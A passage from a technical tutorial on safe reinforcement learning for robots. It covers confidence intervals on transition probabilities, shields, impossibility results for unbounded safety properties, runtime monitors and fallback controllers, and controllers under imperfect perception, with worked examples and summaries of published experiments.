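| 0.05 | 72 |
| 0.01 | 368 |
| 0.001 | 3,688 |

The test is less efficient for actions with several outcomes. After 500 slips in 5,000 steps, the intervals for Forward's two observed outcomes have lower ends of 0.092 and 0.891, which leaves a probability of up to 0.017 for other outcomes. The test therefore can't rule out a third outcome that has probability 0.01, although such an outcome would almost certainly have occurred many times in 5,000 steps.

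In a simulator, the engineer can read p_min from the code. If a simulated ghost picks one of four directions at random, no move has a probability below 0.25. A physical robot has no such natural minimum, since a wheel bearing may seize once in ten million steps. The engineer could use failure rates from component tests, but these tests don't rule out unknown failures. A physical barrier at the edge would be better evidence that Away can't cause a fall than any assumed p_min.

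For a short task, the engineer can also do without p_min by adding the probability of an unseen outcome to the bound. If the data show that unseen outcomes have a total probability of at most 0.001 for each action, the chance of an unseen outcome during a crossing of at most six actions is at most 0.006. Adding 0.006 to the fall probability computed from the known outcomes gives a valid upper bound. For a robot that takes thousands of actions, the added probability makes the bound useless.

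### Shields built from intervals

Intervals can replace exact probabilities in a shield too. The shield in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives the robot a risk budget, as in the previous section, but requires the average next budget to stay within the current one even under the worst probabilities in the intervals. If the true probabilities lie in the intervals, every policy the shield allows stays within the risk limit in the real MDP. This guarantee holds from the first step of training because data collection happens beforehand.

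The paper tests the method on two variants each of a media streaming task, a grid world with coloured regions and bombs, and Pacman. It computes the intervals at an overall confidence of 95%, from between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state and action. One version of the shield is given the graph, and another is given only p_min. The paper compares these with a shield that treats the observed frequencies as exact and one that uses the true probabilities.

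Both interval shields met the safety requirement in the tests. The shield based on observed frequencies often earned high rewards but frequently failed the requirement when the number of samples was small or moderate. The interval shields were cautious and earned less with little data, but their rewards approached those of the shield with the true probabilities as the number of samples increased. In the slippery Pacman variant, the smallest samples gave intervals so wide that no shield could meet the limit.

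Each evaluation used only 15 episodes, which is enough to detect frequent violations but not to confirm a small risk limit. The evidence for small limits is the theorem, and the tests mainly show that the intervals were narrow enough to be useful. The samples also came from a simulator. A physical robot on the ledge would fall about 2,000 times in 20,000 attempts at Forward in N3.

The ledge example shows why observed frequencies are unreliable. Suppose the limit on the fall probability is 0.005, so the table with Forward in N3 should be rejected. An engineer who squares the observed slip frequency will accept the table after 3 or fewer slips in 50 steps, because (3/50)² = 0.0036. This happens in a quarter of all 50-step data sets. With the Clopper-Pearson interval, 50 steps are never enough to accept the table, because the worst-case fall probability is 0.0051 even with no slips.

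### Working from a fixed log

Sometimes an engineer has only a log from an earlier controller and can't collect more data. Galesloot and colleagues build a shield for this case. They assume that the engineer knows the graph and which states are unsafe, and they estimate the probabilities from the log. For the intervals they use Hoeffding's inequality, which adds and subtracts the same margin on both sides of the estimate:

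√( ln(2/τ) / (2n) )

For 5 slips in 50 steps, the margin is 0.192, which puts the upper end of the interval at 0.292, compared with an upper end of 0.218 for Clopper-Pearson. The wider interval raises the worst-case fall probability from 0.048 to 0.085. Galesloot and colleagues say that they chose these intervals for simplicity and that tighter ones are possible.

Their shield allows an action if, even in the worst case, the robot could still, with probability greater than 1 − θ, reach its target without entering an unsafe state. The theorem guarantees, with the chosen confidence, that every allowed action really has this property. But the shield ignores risks the robot has already taken, so, like the additive δ-shield, it doesn't limit the total risk.

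The method combines the shield with an algorithm that learns a better policy from the log but copies the earlier controller wherever the log contains too little data. The shield also removes unsafe actions from the copied controller. Without the shield, the algorithm relies on the earlier controller being safe in situations that are rare in the log.

The experiments covered randomly generated MDPs, a boat near a waterfall, Frozen Lake, and a Pacman maze with 118,000 states, and each was repeated 1,000 times. Shielding helped most when the log was small. In Pacman, the worst 1% of shielded runs did better on average than the average unshielded run. In Frozen Lake, shielded policies learned from small logs avoided the holes but didn't reach the goal. In the random MDPs, many actions carried some risk of a trap, and even the shielded policies started with slightly negative rewards.

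If no action in a state meets the threshold, the implementation allows the actions that come closest. This keeps the robot moving, but the guarantee no longer applies because the theorem assumes that a safe enough action always exists.

### Building the shield during training

*RECREG* has three modes for different amounts of prior knowledge. In all of them, the robot has one Q-table for its task and another for a backup policy meant to minimize risk. The shield executes the task policy's action if the risk of taking it and then following the backup policy is below a limit for that step. Otherwise, it executes the backup policy's action.

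| Mode | How the shield obtains the risk | When the guarantee applies |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Model checking with known transition probabilities | From the start of training |
| Model-based | Model checking with observed frequencies | After enough visits to every state and action, with high probability |
| Model-free | A further set of Q-values that estimate the risk directly | In the limit of training |

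The analysis assumes that if an action's risk of eventual harm reaches the step limit, its risk of harm within a fixed horizon of H steps also reaches that limit. For a car that is too close to an obstacle to stop, H is the short time until the crash.

In the model-based mode, the number of visits required for each state and action is of the order of

(H/ε′)² · |S| · log(|A| |S| / δ)

where ε′ is the permitted error in the risk and δ the permitted probability of failure. For the ledge, with its eight states, H = 6, ε′ = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this is about 17 million before constants. The 5,000 steps in the earlier calculation were enough for a useful bound because they assumed a shared slip probability and served to check only one table. The general theorem has to cover any model of the same size.

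The step limits are meant to keep the total risk within an overall limit ε. The theorem requires the backup policy's starting risk to be below ε and the step limits to add up to at most ε. These conditions don't seem to be enough as stated. Suppose ε is 0.1 and a task has two steps, each with a limit of 0.05. The first step has only one action, which causes harm with probability 0.09. The second has a safe action and one that causes harm with probability 0.04. The shield allows the riskier action, so the total risk can reach 0.09 + 0.91 × 0.04 ≈ 0.126. The bound holds if the starting risk plus the step limits is at most ε.

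In experiments with Q-tables, the shields that learned during training almost always reached the required safety probability, with exceptions mainly in larger state spaces. The exact mode also earned higher returns than the risk-budget shield of Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall in all four tasks where the paper compares them. In the media streaming task, its average return was −21.4, against −26.0 for the risk-budget shield. Its measured safety there was 0.951, below the required 0.96, a shortfall the paper treats as sampling error. According to the paper, the returns differ because budgets give the robot many more actions to learn about.

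The model-based and model-free modes have no guarantee early in training. *Probabilistic Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Constraints in Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Policy-Switching* (Lin, Yüksel and colleagues, 2024) points out that a guarantee from the first episode is impossible without some prior knowledge of the transition probabilities. It assumes that the engineer knows which outcomes each action can have and which of them have a probability of at least 1 − ε. On the ledge, an engineer who knew that Forward avoids a slip with probability at least 0.8 could bound the fall probability of the table with Forward in N3 by 0.2² = 0.04 before the robot took a step.

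Before each episode, the robot chooses at random between a policy meant to satisfy the safety requirement and one that learns to earn rewards. Suppose the requirement is a success probability of 0.9 and the first policy succeeds with probability at least 0.96. The robot can then use the second policy in 6% of episodes and still meet the requirement, even if that policy always fails, because 0.94 × 0.96 ≈ 0.902. The method covers only requirements with a time limit.

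### Why unbounded tasks defeat any fixed amount of data

A crossing of the ledge ends within six actions, but some robots have tasks that never end. Suppose a robot has to patrol one of two corridors forever. It starts in corridor A and can move to corridor B, but it can't come back. One corridor is perfectly safe, and in the other the floor gives way with probability p on each lap. The robot has no information about which is which. If p is one in a million, 1,000 simulated laps of each corridor would almost certainly reveal no difference. If the robot then chooses the unsafe corridor, it will eventually fall with probability 1.

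*A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses a pair of MDPs like this to prove that no PAC algorithm exists for safety properties in general. A PAC algorithm produces, with a stated confidence, at most N policies that are not close to optimal. The bound N may depend on the number of states and actions, the property, and the required accuracy and confidence, but not on the unknown transition probabilities.

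To prove this by counting, suppose the algorithm exists and let it produce 2N + 1 policies. Choose p so small that probably no collapse will occur during this time. Without a collapse, the algorithm receives the same data whichever corridor is dangerous, so it produces the same policies in both cases. Its guarantee requires at least N + 1 good policies in each case. No policy is good in both cases, so the algorithm would have to produce at least 2N + 2 policies, which contradicts the total of 2N + 1.

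Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) prove in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* that an LTL formula is PAC-learnable if and only if it is finitary, meaning that every run satisfies or violates it within a fixed number of steps. "Avoid the bad state for 100 steps" is finitary, but G ¬bad is not, because a robot that has been safe for any number of steps might still enter the bad state on the next one. The result holds even if the learner can use a simulator to sample any action in any state.

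Their proof also gives a minimum number of samples. In their simplest pair of MDPs, the robot waits in a state with two actions. One action leads to a good state with probability p at each step, and the other leads to a bad state with the same probability. The second MDP is identical except that the actions swap roles. Until the robot has left the waiting state at least once, it can only guess, so in at least one of the MDPs it is wrong at least half the time. The probability of N samples without an exit is at least (1 − p)ᴺ. To keep the probability of error below δ, the learner therefore needs

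½ · (1 − p)ᴺ ≤ δ, which means N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

With δ = 0.05, this is 22 samples for p = 0.1, about 2,300 for p = 0.001, and 2.3 million for p = 10⁻⁶. The number is finite for any given p, but an engineer who doesn't know p can't tell whether the robot has collected enough samples. Yang and colleagues tested several existing learning algorithms on such MDPs and found that the algorithms needed many more samples as p decreased.

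The underlying difficulty is that a tiny change in a probability can cause a large change in the long-run risk. In the patrol example, the risk of eventually falling is 0 if p is 0 and 1 if p is above 0. An interval for p that includes both 0 and positive values therefore gives no information about the long-run risk. *RECREG* avoids the impossibility result by assuming a known horizon H, but on the patrol H depends on p. If p is one in a million, the risk takes about 10,000 laps to reach 1%.

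### Ways around the impossibility

These theorems show that no algorithm can work in every environment with a number of samples fixed in advance. An engineer can still get a guarantee by changing the property or knowing more about the environment.

With a time limit, transitions too rare to observe add little risk. If a patrol lasts 1,000 laps and p is one in a million, the wrong corridor carries a risk of only 0.001 per patrol. Showing that the risk is low can still take a lot of data. To show with a 95% Clopper-Pearson interval that the risk per patrol is at most 0.01, the robot needs about 370,000 laps without a collapse. Testing complete patrols would take just as many laps (370 patrols), so estimating a model saves no data here. It saved data on the ledge because a fall required two slips, and the engineer could measure slips separately.

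Discounting has a similar effect. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* cites a proof that small errors in the transition probabilities cause only small errors in discounted reward. With γ = 0.99 and p equal to one in a million, the expected discounted penalty for choosing the wrong corridor is about one ten-thousandth of the penalty for a fall. The learner can get close to the optimum because the two corridors have almost the same discounted value, even though one of them leads to a certain fall. Some methods choose a discount factor so close to 1 that the optimal policy also maximizes the probability of satisfying the original formula, but how close it must be depends on the unknown transition probabilities.

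A known minimum probability also removes the problem. If the engineer knows that a dangerous corridor collapses at least once in 1,000 laps on average, 3,688 laps without a collapse are enough to call a corridor safe with high confidence. Knowing the graph helps even more in this example, because it shows which corridor can collapse.

Another option is not to fix the number of samples in advance. *Statistically Model Checking PCTL Specifications on Markov Decision Processes via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Roohi and colleagues, 2020) uses a form of Q-learning that keeps a lower and an upper bound for each entry. To decide whether some policy can satisfy a property with probability above a given threshold, the program collects samples until both bounds lie on the same side of the threshold. If the best achievable probability differs from the threshold, the program stops with probability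 1, but the time it will take isn't known beforehand. On the ledge with the crate, the safest policy avoids a fall with probability exactly 0.99, so a program that tests for 0.99 might never stop.

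## Runtime monitors and fallback controllers

If a pipe starts leaking a week after an engineer measured the slip probability and makes the ledge more slippery, the earlier proof will not reveal the change. A monitor that observes the robot while it runs may detect it, but whether the monitor can prevent a fall depends on what it checks and when.

### Three kinds of monitor

An action monitor checks a proposed action before the robot carries it out. A model monitor checks whether the model allows the transition the robot has just made. A violation monitor checks whether the robot has broken the safety property.

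| Monitor | Example of an alarm on the ledge | Can it prevent a fall? |
|---|---|---|
| Action | The table proposes Forward in N3 | Yes, if the model is right |
| Model | The robot took Away in N2 and is still in N2 | Only a later one, if the robot can still be saved |
| Violation | The robot has gone over the edge | No |

Every shield contains an action monitor, which predicts what an action will do and so is only as accurate as its model. A model monitor compares the model's prediction with what happened, so it can expose errors in the model, but only after a transition has gone wrong. The alarm comes in time if Away leaves the robot where it was, but if Away sends the robot over the edge, the model monitor and the violation monitor raise their alarms at the same moment.

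A violation monitor is still useful. If a company has 50 robots on similar ledges, the first fall can stop the other 49.

### The Simplex arrangement

The Simplex architecture is a standard way to let a safe controller take over from an untrusted one. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller that needs no guarantees, a high-assurance fallback controller, and a decision module that switches between them. In a Q-table robot, the Q-table is the high-performance controller.

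The safety proof requires a set R of states that contains no bad states and that the robot never leaves while the fallback is in control. The decision module uses the table's action only if every state that action could lead to is in R. Otherwise it uses the fallback's action, which also keeps the robot in R. A robot that starts in R therefore stays there, whatever the table contains.

The decision module must switch to the fallback controller while the fallback can still succeed, so checking only the current state is not enough. Suppose a robot drives towards a wall at 2 m/s, chooses an action ten times a second, and can brake at 2 m/s², so it needs 1 m to stop. If the decision module checks only that the robot is at least 1 m from the wall, it lets the Q-table keep control at 1.05 m. A tenth of a second later, the robot is 0.85 m from the wall and can no longer stop in time.

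If the table's actions also include accelerating at 1 m/s², the robot may travel 0.205 m and reach 2.1 m/s before the next decision. It then needs about 1.10 m to stop, so the decision module has to reject that acceleration at any distance below about 1.31 m.

The safety game behind an absolute shield finds the largest region in which at least one controller could keep the robot safe. Simplex needs a proof for only one simple controller, which is often easier, but its safe region R may be much smaller. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, point out that a small region limits how often the high-performance controller can act. They give a mobile robot several fallback controllers and construct the safe region for its current circumstances while it runs. They report that the robot remained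 safe when they injected faults.

The fallback should also differ from the main controller in design. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that redundant copies can share the same design faults.

Another option is to search for a safe continuation before each action. *Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2020) uses a safety controller that checks whether some sequence of actions would avoid harm for the next T steps. The horizon has to be long enough. Suppose a robot is 0.8 m from the wall and moving towards it at 2 m/s. After braking for three steps, it is still 0.29 m away, so a three-step check finds a safe sequence. But it is still moving at 1.4 m/s and needs another 0.49 m to stop.

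If no safe sequence exists, Zhou and colleagues' controller can still predict the violation up to T steps ahead, which may leave time for more drastic measures. They note that frequent switching can make a system behave badly. They also use the safety controller's corrections to retrain the policy so that it needs fewer of them.

### Deriving monitors from a proof

An engineer who writes a monitor by hand may get a formula slightly wrong, and then the proof doesn't cover what runs on the robot. Mitsch and Platzer (2016) derive the monitor from the verified model instead, using a method called ModelPlex. In their 2014 slides, they call it "Simplex for Hybrid System Models".

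The starting point is a statement that an engineer proves in KeYmaera X, the theorem prover used for the ACAS X regions:

init → [(ctrl; plant)*] safe

Here ctrl lists the actions the controller may take, and plant contains the differential equations for the robot's motion. The star means any number of repetitions, and the square brackets mean that "safe" holds after every possible run. The whole statement means that a robot that starts in a state satisfying init stays safe as long as it follows ctrl and moves according to plant.

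ModelPlex turns this into plain arithmetic and proves the result correct. Mitsch notes in *Towards Verification-Driven Control Reinforcement Learning* that such formulas take little computation at run time. For a car that accelerates at 2 m/s² for half a second from 10 m/s, the model monitor checks that its speed is 11 m/s and it has moved 5.25 m. Real measurements will never match these numbers exactly, so a usable model has to allow a range. Widening the range reduces false alarms but makes the controller more cautious, because the proof has to cover everything in the range.

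In *VeriPhy*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) extend the chain of proofs to the program that runs on the robot and test the result on commodity hardware. The remaining assumption is that the physical environment matches the model, which the monitors check as the robot runs.

### Justified Speculative Control

Fulton and Platzer (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, combine both ModelPlex monitors with a learner and call the method Justified Speculative Control (JSC). Each step works as follows:

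1. The model monitor checks the last transition.
2. If the transition fits the model, the learner chooses among the actions that the action monitor accepts.
3. If it doesn't fit, the learner may choose any action.
4. The system carries out the action and the learner updates its Q-table or other policy.

Their example is one car following another. Let p be the gap between the cars and v its rate of change, so v is negative when the gap is shrinking. The follower can accelerate relative to the leader at A to widen the gap or at −B to narrow it. It can also hold its relative speed, but only if v is 0. The cars don't collide as long as p stays at or above 0.

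Widening the gap is always allowed. If T is the longest time between decisions, narrowing it is allowed only if

p + vT − BT²/2 − (v − BT)²/(2A) ≥ 0

The first three terms give the gap after T seconds, and the last term is the distance the follower then needs to stop closing in. With v = −2, A = 2, B = 1 and T = 0.1, the gap must be at least 1.31 m, the same as in the wall example. The two problems are the same if the leading car is standing still.

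The theorem guarantees that every state the learner visits during training is safe if two premises hold. The safety statement must be true of the model, and every transition the real environment makes after an allowed action must be possible in the model. The proof uses an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every allowed step preserves. For the cars, the natural invariant is p ≥ v²/(2A), which means that the follower still has room to stop closing in. Fulton and Platzer extend the result to the finished policy if it has a fallback known to be safe.

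A Q-table was trained with and without JSC, and each resulting policy was then tested from 12,848 starting states, excluding those from which a crash was unavoidable.

| Training steps | JSC: crash / fall behind / steady | Ordinary Q-learning: crash / fall behind / steady |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 / 12,559 / 289 | 10,644 / 2,162 / 42 |
| 10,000 | 0 / 12,538 / 310 | 10,462 / 2,291 / 95 |
| 100,000 | 0 / 12,375 / 473 | 10,492 / 2,284 / 72 |

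JSC prevented every crash, as the theorem predicts. According to the paper's text, it also had significantly fewer "fall-behind" cases, in which the follower brakes too often and loses the leading car, but the table shows more than five times as many. After 100,000 steps, the JSC car still lost the leader from 96% of the starting states. It achieved steady following more often than the ordinary learner, but that learner is a weak baseline because it crashed from over 80% of the starting states and hardly improved with training.

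### What to do when the model is wrong

Once the model monitor raises an alarm, the theorem's second premise is false and the guarantee no longer holds. JSC then removes all restrictions on the learner. Fulton and Platzer justify this on the grounds that the list of allowed actions came from a model that has just turned out to be inaccurate.

To test this, they injected faults that moved the cars two units closer together with a probability of 5%. Policies trained with JSC crashed from 3, 7 and 5 of the 12,848 starting states after the three lengths of training, compared with more than 10,500 each time for ordinary Q-learning. They attribute all the JSC crashes to the injected faults. In a variant, the learner was rewarded for returning to states that the model describes. With a 50% chance of a fault, this reduced crashing states from 41 to 34, which is a small difference to draw conclusions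 from.

Letting the learner choose freely is defensible if no simple action is safe. An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, and a car on ice may do better to steer than to brake. It is more defensible if the learner has practised in similar conditions, for example in a simulator with injected faults.

A Q-table learned under a shield has had no such training. Suppose the robot on the ledge takes Away in N1, but its wheels spin and it stays where it is. The model allows only F1 as the next state, so the monitor raises an alarm, which lifts the restrictions and lets the robot choose Forward. If blocked entries received no updates during training, the greedy policy chooses Forward, just as it does when somebody switches off the shield. Fulton and Platzer's full model monitor also raises an alarm if the proof forbids the last action, so the restrictions stay off after each such move, and the robot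 can go forward all the way along the edge. Stopping or trying Away again would have been safer.

Stopping is better if it depends on fewer assumptions than the action it replaces. Standing still on the ledge depends on little more than the ledge holding, but stopping a moving robot depends on its brakes. If the robot by the wall brakes at 1.5 m/s² instead of 2 m/s², and the fallback takes over at the last permitted point, 1 m from the wall, the robot hits the wall at 1 m/s. A model monitor can detect the weak brakes after the first tenth of a second, when the robot has slowed by 0.15 m/s instead of 0.2 m/s, but by then it can't avoid a collision. A short brake test several metres from the wall would have revealed the fault in time.

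### Keeping several candidate models

*Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) starts with a set of models, each with its own safety proof and monitors. The learner may take an action only if it is safe under every remaining model. After each step, the program discards the models that the observed transition contradicts.

Suppose there are three models of the robot's brakes, with decelerations of 1, 1.5 and 2 m/s². From 2 m/s, the stopping distances are 2, 1.33 and 1 m, so the robot must at first allow for 2 m. If a brake test slows it by 0.15 m/s in a tenth of a second, only the 1.5 m/s² model remains, and the robot may then go closer to the wall.

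The safety theorem requires that one of the initial models be accurate. No observation can contradict that model, so it always stays in the set, and the robot takes only actions that are safe according to it. There must also always be at least one action that is safe according to all remaining models.

If the real deceleration is 0.8 m/s², the brake test rules out all three models. The published algorithm allows an action if it is safe in every remaining model, so it allows every action once no models remain. A robot should instead stop when no models remain, preferably using a fallback that needs little braking.

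Fulton and Platzer obtain the initial models by applying standard changes to an existing model and its proof together, such as adding a disturbance or making a stationary obstacle move. In a cruise-control experiment, an unknown factor changed the car's acceleration and stayed constant within each episode. Over 1,000 training episodes, the new method had no crashes, while JSC had 204. The new method also earned more reward. The set of models included this kind of error, so the experiment does not test how the method performs when an error is unanticipated.

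### Proofs with adjustable parameters

A list of three decelerations doesn't cover the values between them. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, by Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), uses a single proof with bounds on the unknown quantities. The robot starts with cautious bounds and tightens them as it collects measurements. The proof must also show that states that counted as safe still do when a bound is tightened, so new measurements can't strand the robot.

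The method allows for measurement noise. Suppose the robot measures its deceleration with a standard error of 0.2 m/s² and accepts a one in a million chance that its lower bound is too high. The bound is then 4.75 standard errors, or 0.95 m/s², below the measured value.

| Measurements averaging 2 m/s² | Lower bound on deceleration | Stopping distance from 2 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 − 4.75 × 0.2 = 1.05 m/s² | 1.90 m |
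| 25 | 2 − 4.75 × 0.2/√25 = 1.81 m/s² | 1.10 m |

Each new bound uses up part of a total error budget. If the budget is one in a thousand, the robot can make 1,000 updates. If the environment fits the theorem's assumptions, the probability that the robot ever becomes unsafe is at most the initial budget. When the budget runs out, the robot keeps its current bounds and the guarantee still holds.

The learner can decide when to update the bounds, but it may not select measurements by their values. Keeping only the most favourable of 25 measurements would make a wrong bound up to 25 times as likely. For a similar reason, the program never reuses a measurement in a later control cycle.

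Feng and colleagues compared adaptive shields with fixed shields and with no shield. These results are from three of their tasks, averaged over three training runs.

| Task | Training crashes without a shield | Final reward: no shield / fixed / adaptive |
|---|---|---|
| Train on a hill | 111 | 8.3 / 5.5 / 7.0 |
| Finding a bridge over a river at night | 326 | 3.9 / −5.0 / 4.2 |
| Variant of ACAS X | 987 | 6.7 / 4.5 / 6.6 |

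No shielded learner crashed. Three runs are too few to confirm a budget of one in a thousand, but the experiments show that a fixed shield can be too cautious to be useful. In the river task, the robot had to learn to approach the water, switch on its lamp and search for the bridge, which it could not do with a shield that was never updated with new information.

This approach requires an expert to write the model and its proofs. The case studies required 32 proofs, of which KeYmaera X completed 27 automatically or with trivial help. According to the paper, an experienced user can complete each of the other five in under an hour.

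### Repairing the specification

A broken assumption can leave the robot with requirements it can't meet at the same time. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a pump in a mine. The pump must run after the water gets high and be off after methane appears, because running it then could cause an explosion. The original specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, every action breaks a requirement, and the shield's behaviour is undefined.

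One system monitors its assumptions and pauses normal operation when one of them fails. A program then weakens the assumptions until they fit what has happened. If no controller can meet the requirements under the new assumptions, the program weakens the requirements too and computes a new shield. In a mine example, the weakened requirement is to pump after high water only if there is no methane.

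Georgescu and colleagues prove that the repaired assumptions fit the observed run, and that some controller can meet the repaired requirements whenever these assumptions hold. This guarantees less than the original specification required, because the mine may now flood while methane is present. The theorem also doesn't determine which requirement is weakened. A repair that ran the pump despite the methane could also satisfy it, so an engineer should specify beforehand which requirements the program must never weaken.

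After the assumption failed, the adaptive shield met the repaired requirements in every test run, while a shield built from the original specification never met them, although its average reward was slightly higher (−747 against −765). In the submarine game Seaquest, oxygen started to run out twice as fast below a certain level, which violated the assumption about it. The repair kept the requirement never to run out of oxygen and dropped only those obligations to reach divers that were no longer achievable.

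A simulation can easily pause while the program computes the repair, but a physical robot needs a fallback controller during that time. Georgescu and colleagues acknowledge that this computation can become a bottleneck when specifications are large or repairs are frequent.

### What one run reveals about probabilities

After a single fall, a violation monitor can report that G ¬bad is false, but the fall doesn't prove that P≤0.01(◇ bad) is false. A fall on one crossing chosen in advance would be fairly strong evidence against the bound, since its probability is at most 1% if the bound holds. But if 100 robots that only just meet the bound each make one crossing, at least one will probably fall. A crossing without a fall provides almost no evidence either way.

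A model monitor that checks only which transitions are possible has the same limitation. A slip from F1 to N2 fits the ledge model whether slips occur once in ten moves or once in three.

A long run contains more information because the robot repeats the same kind of move many times. Each crossing has three Forward moves, so 33 crossings provide about 100 chances to slip. Suppose a monitor raises an alarm if at least 18 of 100 moves end in a slip. If the slip probability is still 0.1, the chance of a false alarm is about 1%. If it has doubled to 0.2, the monitor misses the change about 27% of the time. These figures assume that the moves are independent and that the slip probability is constant over the 100 moves.

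Repeating the test makes at least one false alarm more likely. After 100 separate blocks of 100 moves, the chance is about 63% if the floor never changes. The engineer can divide a fixed error budget among the tests, as Feng and colleagues do for their bounds, but each test then requires stronger evidence, so the robot spends longer on a slippery floor before the monitor raises an alarm.

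## How a proved policy can still fail on the robot

A monitor that counts slips works only if the robot's memory is intact and its sensors can distinguish the near lane from the far one. It also checks only for the changes its designer thought of. The proofs in the earlier sections depend on similar conditions, which mathematics can't establish.

### Harms that the property leaves out

A delivery robot that provably never touches a wall may still stop in front of a fire exit or turn so sharply that it drops its load. The proof is correct, but the engineer specified only that the robot must not touch walls.

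The usual defence is to list the possible harms first and then check a property for each. A new property may need a larger model. For example, to check that the robot never drops its load, the state has to include whether the robot is carrying one. Each yes-or-no variable can double the number of states, so three can turn a million states into eight million.

Amir, Corsi and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems*, show why checking for collisions is not enough. They trained 780 neural network policies to steer a Turtlebot, a small wheeled robot with laser distance sensors, towards a target. All the policies had success rates of at least 96% in training, which gave little reason to prefer one over another. The researchers then used a verifier to look for situations where a policy would drive into an obstacle even though another direction was free, and for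 endless loops, such as a robot alternating between right and left turns forever. A collision check would miss this loop because the robot never hits anything. Experiments on a physical Turtlebot confirmed that the policies the verifier had flagged were flawed.

With a Q-table, a program can find such loops by building the Markov chain and looking for reachable states with no route to the goal. But no program can check for a harm that nobody has listed. People discover such harms mainly through trials with the real robot and reports of near misses.

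### Misread states

Suppose the ledge robot's sensor reports F on 5% of visits to N, independently each time, and never makes the opposite mistake. The table is perfect, with Away in every near cell. But when the robot is in N2 and the sensor reports F2, the robot looks up the row for F2 and goes forward along the edge. It therefore takes Forward on 5% of its visits to near cells, like the exploring robot in the section on convergence, and has the same fall risk of about 0.0062 per crossing.

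An absolute shield doesn't help if it uses the same sensor. It also receives the reading F2, where Forward is safe, so it allows the action. A model checker that assumes perfect readings will report a risk of 0. The engineer can get the correct figure by including the sensor errors in the Markov chain, giving Forward a probability of 0.05 in each near cell.

A second sensor can reduce the risk. If the robot treats its cell as N whenever either sensor reports N, it misreads N only when both are wrong. If their errors are independent, this happens with probability 0.05² = 0.0025, and the fall risk drops to about 0.0003. If both sensors always fail together, for example because of glare from a wet floor, the risk stays at 0.0062.

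Remembering earlier moves also helps. Because the robot starts in N1 and Away always leads to F1, it can ignore the sensor for its first move. That alone reduces the fall risk to about 0.001.

### Shields for unreliable perception

A shield can use the same kind of reasoning. After a forward move from F1, the robot is in F2 with probability 0.9 and in N2 with probability 0.1. If the sensor then reports F, the robot can be in N2 only if it slipped and the sensor was wrong, which has probability 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005. Given this reading, the probability of N2 is therefore 0.005/(0.005 + 0.9) ≈ 0.0055. Such a distribution over the possible states is a belief, and an MDP with unreliable or incomplete readings is a partially observable MDP (POMDP).

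The most cautious shield does not use the probabilities and allows only actions that are safe in every state the robot could be in. Here it allows nothing, because Forward is unsafe in N2 and Away is not available in F2. The robot is stuck, even though it is almost certainly in F2. A less cautious shield allows an action if it is safe with probability at least β. With β = 0.95, it allows Forward.

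In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025) use a set of likely states instead of a belief. They use conformal prediction, which calibrates the perception system on labelled examples so that its set contains the true state with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The shield then allows only actions that are safe in every state in the set. They tested it on a simulated Turtlebot that stood in for an aircraft following the centreline of a taxiway. Raising the required probability made the sets larger, which reduced failures but made the robot get stuck more often.

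The 95% is an average over the calibration examples. If 90% of them come from F and 10% from N, a perception system that is always right in F and wrong half the time in N still reaches 95%. A robot that spends more than 10% of its time in N will then misread its state more than 5% of the time. The shield can itself increase the time spent in N, because it changes where the robot goes. Scarbro and colleagues recognize this problem and leave a safety guarantee for robots with imperfect perception to future work.

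*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) avoids this problem by estimating the error rates separately for each true state, so they don't depend on how often the robot visits that state. Each rate gets a Clopper-Pearson interval, as the slip probability did earlier. Because the rates are known only as ranges, the shield tracks a set of beliefs and allows an action only if it is safe with probability at least β under every belief in the set. On the ledge, 5 misreadings in 100 visits to N give an interval of 0.016 to 0.113. At the upper end, the probability of being in N2 after the reading F is about 0.012, so the shield with β = 0.95 still allows Forward.

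Their theorem guarantees, with the chosen confidence in the intervals, that the robot stays safe for H steps with probability at least

(βγ)^H

where γ is the lowest probability that an action which is acceptable in the true state keeps the robot in the safe region. The theorem assumes that the shield always leaves at least one action and that the transition probabilities are known exactly. Even with γ = 1, β = 0.95 guarantees only a probability of 0.36 over 20 steps. To guarantee 0.95 over 20 steps, β has to be about 0.997, and the shield then blocks many more actions.

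Scarbro and Mangal compared this shield with a simpler one that uses a single belief based on the estimated error rates. The results are from 200 simulated runs per setting, with each shield using the β that gave it the fewest failures.

| Task | Single belief: failed / stuck | Set of beliefs: failed / stuck |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft taxiing | 35.5% / 15.5% | 25.5% / 21.5% |
| Grid with obstacles | 16% / 52% | 6% / 80% |

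Tracking the set of beliefs reduced failures in both tasks, but only 14% of the runs in the obstacle grid finished safely. That grid has 50 states and only three readings, so the robot's position is rarely certain. In a pole-balancing task where each reading almost identifies the state, every shield that could be computed reached about 97% to 99% safe runs. In a fourth task, with 344 states, tracking the set of beliefs was too slow to be practical.

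A stuck robot needs a fallback that is safe in every state where it might be. Standing still would do on the ledge.

### A verified car in a real hallway

Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2020), in *Case Study*, tested how well verification results carry over to a physical robot. They trained neural networks to steer a small racing car around a right-angled turn between two hallways. The networks received distances measured by lidar, a laser sensor. They then tried to verify that the car would never come within 0.3 m of a wall during a seven-second run. They succeeded for ten of the twelve controllers they later tested on the real car, and the verifier ran out of time on the other two.

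Each controller made ten runs in the real hallway with most reflective surfaces covered, and ten with the surfaces uncovered.

| Controllers | Crashes, surfaces covered | Crashes, surfaces uncovered |
|---|---|---|
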